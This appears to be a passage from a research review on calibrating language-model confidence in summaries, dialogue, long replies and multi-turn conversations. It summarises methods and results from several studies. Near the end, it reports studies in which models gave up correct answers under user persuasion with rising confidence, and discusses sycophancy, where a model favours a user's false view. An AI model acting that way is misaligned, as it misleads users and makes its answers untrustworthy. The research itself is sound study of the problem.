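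A few labelled questions from the new task may improve calibration more than a large dataset from an old one. On TriviaQA, Srey and colleagues' corrections lowered the average ECE by 0.12 when learned from only eight labelled TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.14 when learned from the whole SciQ training set and 0.07 when learned from PopQA. However, the average AUROC also fell by seven points with eight labels, so eight is probably too few in practice. Ma, Schell and colleagues found that 50 examples were often enough for a substantial improvement on mathematics. A developer who can check 50 answers on the new task should usually do so.

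### Would training on summary consistency carry over?

None of these studies tested a model like SLiC-NLI, which learned to give higher sequence probability to summaries that the source supports. We can therefore only infer what its probabilities would mean on another task.

SLiC-NLI's length-normalised probabilities almost certainly wouldn't give a user a reliable percentage chance that a summary is consistent. Its ranking loss doesn't train them to match that chance, and a correction fitted on one dataset could fail on another. Even within summarization, the ordinary model's summaries were factual far more often on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, so two summaries with the same length-normalised probability could have very different chances of being consistent.

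Some of SLiC-NLI's ranking might carry over to other tasks that have a source text, such as simplifying a document or answering a question from a passage, because adding an unsupported detail is the same kind of mistake in all of them. CANOE's gains in faithful writing also carried over from short questions to summaries. But SLiC-NLI's ranking is already weak, so a modest loss on a new task would leave it with little practical use.

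Calibration seems much less likely to transfer to questions without a source text. A model that has learned to prefer statements supported by its input gets no help from the question "What is the capital of Australia?", which supports "Canberra" no more than "Sydney". Steyvers and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt, since training on comparisons, which SLiC-NLI also uses, did not improve their models' ratings of single answers.

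A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could test a model before and after SLiC-NLI training on summaries, using a passage-based task and a set of questions with no source, and compare how well each version's sequence probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The earlier version is an essential baseline because sequence probabilities often rank answers better than chance without any such training.

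## What can be calibrated in open-ended dialogue?

Researchers can calibrate parts of a conversational reply, but no single standard covers the whole reply. A factual claim is true or false, so a model's confidence in it can match how often claims made with that confidence are true. A reply can also agree or conflict with a document or something said earlier. But most messages have many good replies, and people disagree about which is the most helpful or tactful.

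### One message, many good replies

A summary can be checked against its source text, and two good summaries of one article usually contain much the same information. Dialogue often has neither advantage. Suppose someone writes, "I've just moved to Leeds and don't know anyone. How do I meet people?" A model could suggest a running club, an evening class or volunteering, or it could ask what the person enjoys. All four replies could be good, and there is no source text for judging which is best.

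If we ignore differences in wording, the model might give each of these replies a probability of 0.2 and spread the remaining 0.2 over poor ones. Its most probable reply then has a probability of only 0.2, as if it were guessing among five cities when asked for a capital. Adding up the probabilities of phrasings that share a meaning solved this problem for "Canberra", but it doesn't help here because the replies mean different things. So the semantic confidence is still 0.2, although the model gives a good reply 80% of the time.

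*Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) proposes two confidence measures that allow for several valid outputs. Both use the 100 most probable sequences that beam search finds. The ratio divides the probability of the best sequence by that of the $k$-th best, since a confident model should separate good outputs from average ones. Tail thinness rescales the probabilities to sum to one and adds up their squares. The table applies both measures to invented sets of ten outputs.

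| | Probabilities | Highest | Ratio, $k = 10$ | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good output | 0.91, and nine of 0.01 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.83 |
| Five good outputs | Five of 0.18, five of 0.02 | 0.18 | 9 | 0.16 |
| No preference | Ten of 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The ratio separates the last two rows well, but only if $k$ is larger than the number of good outputs. At $k = 5$ it would be 1 in both rows. Flores and colleagues tune $k$ for each dataset, but in a conversation the number of good replies changes with every message. Tail thinness doesn't require choosing $k$, but it still gives higher scores when there are fewer good outputs. It equals $1/m$ for $m$ equally probable outputs, so a model that split its probability equally among 20 good replies would score 0.05, lower than the 0.1 for a model that split it equally among ten outputs without distinguishing good from bad.

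They tested the measures on translation, question answering and summarization, using small BART and Flan-T5 models, and calculated how strongly each one correlated with output quality. For translation between German and English, tail thinness had a correlation of 0.65 with BART, compared with 0.03 for average token probability. With Flan-T5, tail thinness had the lower correlation, 0.19 compared with 0.37. On news summaries, agreement among outputs sampled with parts of the network switched off correlated with quality more strongly than either new measure did, for both models. The published correlations are absolute values, so they don't show whether higher confidence went with better or worse outputs. These results give little reason to expect the measures to work in dialogue, where the range of good outputs is wider still.

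### Agreement with a document or an earlier turn

Some conversations do provide something to check a reply against. A customer service chatbot may have to answer from a product manual, or a user may have mentioned being vegetarian. An NLI model can then treat the manual or the earlier conversation as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis.

Dialogue researchers have already developed such checks. Q², a metric from 2021, picks out names and noun phrases in a reply, writes a question that each one answers, and answers the question from the document. An NLI model helps compare the two answers. If the reply gives a guarantee of three years and the manual gives two, the answers to "How long is the guarantee?" don't match. The TRUE benchmark, from 2022, included three sets of dialogue replies among its 11 datasets. Large NLI models and question-based metrics both did well on it, with complementary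 strengths.

Entailment scoring therefore carries over reasonably well to replies based on a document. The scores may still be poorly calibrated, as with the NLI model for dialogue fact-checking that needed a temperature of nearly 5.

Ordinary conversation is harder to score. Scoring a whole reply for entailment would penalise "That sounds stressful! The guarantee lasts two years", because the manual doesn't entail the sympathetic remark. Training a model to avoid only contradictions could make it evasive, since a reply like "Interesting, tell me more" contradicts nothing. It would be better to check only the factual statements in a reply and to measure separately whether the reply answers the question.

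Unlikelihood training, which researchers at Facebook AI applied to dialogue in 2019, lowers the probability of contradictory replies directly. Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in a good reply. Unlikelihood training adds a loss for each token of a bad one:

$$L = -\sum_t \log\bigl(1 - p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

A token with probability 0.9 adds 2.30 to this loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 0.11. The method made models less likely to contradict themselves. But if a chatbot says "I have two dogs" after saying that it has no pets, the loss also penalises the harmless words "I have". SLiC's rank loss also lowers the probability of every token in the worse output, but stops once the better output is sufficiently more probable.

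A dialogue version of SLiC-NLI could sample several replies to each message, score their factual statements against the document and the earlier turns, and train the model to rank them. That should reduce invented product details and forgotten facts about the user. It could also encourage copying, as entailment rewards did in summaries, and copying from a manual is even worse in a conversation than in a summary.

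### Matching expressions of doubt to mistakes

When there is no document to check an answer against, a chatbot can at least warn the user that it may be wrong. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, studied this in BlenderBot, an early chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They asked it trivia questions and had people judge whether each answer was right and how confident it sounded. It was right on about 5% of the questions but sounded confident on 29%.

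A separate network learned to predict from BlenderBot's internal states whether an answer was right. BlenderBot was also trained to rewrite an answer with more or less confidence while keeping its content. The combined system sounded confident only when the predicted chance of being right was above 37.5%. For example, BlenderBot had stated that a frogmouth was a kind of amphisbaenian (a burrowing reptile). The new system answered, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." Both answers were wrong, because a frogmouth is a bird, but the second was less misleading.

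The share of confident-sounding answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident-sounding answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793. The number that were both confident and right therefore fell from about 145 to 28. The system hedged most of the answers it got right, and most of its confident answers were still wrong.

The predictor worked almost as well when it was given only the question. It had evidently learned which kinds of question BlenderBot tends to answer wrongly, more than how to recognise a wrong answer. That is enough to decide when to hedge, but it wouldn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

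### Confidence in each claim of a long reply

A trivia answer contains one main claim, whereas a long reply may contain ten, some certain and some doubtful, and a single confidence score for the whole reply hides the difference. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines calibration by the text's effect on a reader. The reader later uses the model's text $z$ to answer a related question $x$ by giving a probability to each possible answer, and the text is calibrated if those probabilities are calibrated.

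This definition allows the model to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "I estimate a 60% chance". It also makes calibration depend on the reader. If the claims a model makes with "I'm fairly sure" are right 80% of the time, the phrase is calibrated for a reader who takes it to mean 80% but not for one who takes it to mean 95%.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model combine them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama learned to imitate these summaries. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of

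$$R = \log f(x, z)_y,$$

where $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that a simulated reader gives to the correct answer $y$. If the text leads the reader to give 60% to one diagnosis and 40% to another, and the second is correct, the reward is log 0.4 = −0.92. If it had left the second diagnosis only 1%, the reward would have been −4.61.

After training on trivia questions, the model's text was much better calibrated than that of a model rewarded only for correct facts, and at least as accurate. The result held for human readers on trivia, for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions, and for biographies, which were not in the training data. However, part of the accuracy gain on biographies came from vaguer claims. For example, "He made significant contributions to racing" is more likely to be correct than a list of the cars someone designed, but less useful.

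*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Software can read these scores more easily than phrases. One version uses reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward. The other uses DPO on pairs of texts that differ only in their scores, which come from a fact-checker in the preferred text and are random in the rejected one. The model isn't penalised for a false sentence as long as it gives that sentence a low score.

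The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The training topics came from WildHallucinations, which takes them from real chatbot conversations. Biographies and PopQA were used only for testing. LUQ is an earlier method that compares several sampled replies. This version of ECE allows factuality scores between 0 and 1 because a sentence can be partly true.

| Method | ECE: WildHallucinations, biographies, PopQA | Rank correlation with factuality |
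|---|---|---|
| Prompting the untrained model | 0.06, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.22, 0.30, 0.23 | 0.57, 0.64, 0.63 |
| LoVeC, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.15, 0.26, 0.28 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.53 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.05, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.67, 0.63 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.08, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.63, 0.69, 0.63 |

The untrained model's ECE of 0.06 on WildHallucinations is misleading, because its scores hardly distinguished true sentences from false ones. LUQ ranked the sentences almost as well as LoVeC did, so rescaling LUQ's scores might remove much of the difference in ECE. LoVeC's clearest practical advantage is speed, since it doesn't need extra samples and ran about 20 times faster. Combining the two methods improved the rank correlation by about five points.

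More recent methods work with claims rather than sentences. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses one model to split a reply into claims of at most 15 words and another model or a web search to check them. It then adjusts each claim's confidence score with temperature scaling or a similar correction. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model reasons about each claim and its confidence during training, and can later leave out doubtful claims.

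Leaving out claims can make a reply incoherent, especially if later claims depend on the missing ones. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, accept or reject whole replies instead. A scoring model estimates the chance that each claim is true if the earlier ones are, and the system keeps a reply only if the product of these scores reaches a threshold $\tau$:

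$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} s(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}) \ge \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is set using example prompts so that the share of replies containing a false claim should stay below a chosen limit. If no sampled reply passes, the system declines to answer. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the threshold allows for their errors. On biographies and mathematics problems, this method gave more useful replies than deleting doubtful claims, with the same statistical guarantee.

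The guarantee applies on average over prompts like those used to set the threshold, so it would no longer hold if a chatbot's users started asking about other subjects. The product of the claim scores also falls with every added claim, just as sequence probability falls with every token. Ten claims scored at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and 20 give 0.36. A strict threshold therefore favours replies that make few claims, which isn't always what the user needs.

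### Calibration over several turns

A user can also push back on an answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions, then sent messages meant to persuade each model to change its answer until it gave in. They calculated ECE separately for the answers at each turn $T$, a measure they call ECE@T. An average over the whole conversation could hide opposite errors at different turns.

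Averaged over three sets of questions and five measures of confidence, ECE rose from the first turn to the second by 10.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.6 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The table shows three of those measures and MTCal, the researchers' own method. Each cell gives the average ECE at the first and second turns.

| Confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
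|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.13 → 0.28 | 0.23 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.21 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.26 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.46 | 0.30 → 0.33 |
| P(True) | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| MTCal | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.05 |

Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and often became more confident as it did so. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

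The conversation seems to cause much of the miscalibration. On TriviaQA, the length-normalised probability of Llama's second answer had an ECE of 0.26 when the calculation included the persuasive message. When Zhang, Li and colleagues calculated the probability of the same answers given only the original question, the ECE was 0.08, about the same as at the first turn. A message arguing for "Sydney" makes the word more predictable without making it more likely to be right. Leaving the message out removes this effect, but it would also discard a genuine correction from the user.

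MTCal trains a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal states. For each turn, it sorts the training answers into groups by their original probability and learns to predict the accuracy of each group. It was also well calibrated on questions from other datasets. But its low ECE makes it look more informative than it is. On TriviaQA with Llama, the Brier score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, and assigning every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25.

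The researchers' ConfChat method uses MTCal to choose what the model writes. It combines the probability of each candidate token with MTCal's confidence, and gives extra weight to tokens that also scored well at the first turn. This raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3% and kept accuracy fairly stable under persuasion.

The experiment covers short factual questions. MTCal requires access to the model's internal states and gives one confidence per turn, so it can't rate individual claims in a long reply. A model that never changed its answer would do well in the persuasion test. Since users in real conversations are sometimes right to object, a fuller test would include correct objections, and such a model would do badly on it.

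### Matching the mix of replies

A developer might want a chatbot to suggest different things to different people who send the Leeds message, instead of always recommending a running club. Calibration would then mean matching a distribution the developer chooses, such as four suggestions that each appear in a quarter of replies. This is closer to matching the frequencies of human text than to matching correctness, except that the target frequencies come from the developer.

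In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate random numbers with the right probabilities. They prompted the models for one number from a named distribution, so the right probability of every answer is known. Suppose the target gives "10" a probability of 0.2, "12" 0.3 and "25" 0.5, and each digit is a token. The first token should then be "1" half the time, and after "1" the next should be "0" 40% of the time and "2" 60%. One version of the training uses these token probabilities as targets, and the other trains on numbers drawn from the distribution.

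Across 12 models, both versions typically cut the sampling error by a factor of two to four, including on distributions outside the training data. The training also affected answers to requests such as "Name a random city". The table compares four models before and after training with the version that uses token probabilities. The first column gives the share of distinct answers among 100 samples. NoveltyBench draws ten replies to an open-ended prompt and gives credit for quality only to the first reply with each meaning. The last column combines scores from tests of knowledge and reasoning.

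| Model | Different answers | NoveltyBench | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 11% → 49% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% → 40% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% → 19% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36% → 73% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 0.46 → 0.33 |

Training with random numbers can make a model's ordinary replies more varied, which is encouraging for dialogue. NoveltyBench scores rose for eight of the 12 models. The risk is that replies become more varied but less useful, as happened with GPT-OSS. The models also got worse at arithmetic, perhaps because the training teaches them to answer briefly without reasoning. The study doesn't establish what mix of replies to the Leeds message would be right.

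Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, a method from Meta, let developers specify the mix. The model writes several outputs for one prompt, a program sorts them into categories, and each output gets a reward based on how common its category is. The simplest version is

$$R(z) = P^*(z) - \hat{P}(z),$$

where $P^*(z)$ is the target share of category $z$ and $\hat{P}(z)$ is its share in the sample. Suppose the target is 20% for each of five languages, and of 16 outputs eight are in English and one is in Hindi. The English outputs get a reward of 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, and the Hindi one gets 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. If the whole target were on the right answer, this would be the same reward that lowers the Brier score in multiple-choice training.

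Another version uses $P^*(z)/\hat{P}(z) - 1$, which gives the English outputs −0.6 and the Hindi output 2.2, so it corrects rare categories more strongly. No version can reward a category that is missing from the sample. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples from every category, though in some runs a category still almost disappeared.

The experiments had Qwen3 4B solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. Rewarding only correct answers made the model favour one language. The new rewards brought the mix of languages close to the target of an even split, but accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. Part of that drop may come from making the model use its weaker languages.

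The method hasn't been tested on dialogue. A developer could sort replies into types such as advice, sympathy and follow-up questions, but would have to decide how often each type is appropriate for a given prompt. Someone who asks when a shop closes always wants a fact, while someone whose father has just died probably doesn't want a list of tips. The reward formula allows a different target for each prompt, but the experiments all used the same target for every prompt.

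### Helpfulness, tone and opinion

The methods for long replies leave out the parts that people can't easily check. Band and colleagues removed subjective claims from the biographies before measuring calibration. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues limited LoVeC to factual accuracy because it can be judged more objectively than creativity or coherence. In a reply to the Leeds message, such methods could assign a confidence to "The running club meets on Tuesdays" but not to "A running club would suit you".

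A judgment of helpfulness can become a forecast if someone defines an outcome. A developer could ask users a month later whether they had tried the suggestion and met anyone. If 30% of users given a certain kind of advice had done both, 30% would be a calibrated confidence in that advice. Collecting the data is slow, and users who ignore the advice or never reply make it hard to interpret. Band and colleagues used questions with known answers partly because it is difficult to trace how a text affects people's later decisions.

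Tone and opinion don't have an outcome of this kind, though a developer can calibrate a prediction of how many people will prefer one reply to another. If 70% of raters prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one, 70% is the right confidence that the next rater will too. But a different group might prefer the blunt reply, and the user may belong to the other 30%.

Popular replies can also be false. Zhang, Li and colleagues link their models' weakness under persuasion to sycophancy, the tendency to favour the user's opinion over accuracy. A model trained to rank replies by how much users like them could learn to agree with a user who insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A consistency metric could penalise that reply if the conversation included a reliable source. For a question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, the metric could be used to check the facts in the argument and whether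 the model had contradicted itself, but not to decide which conclusion the model should reach.
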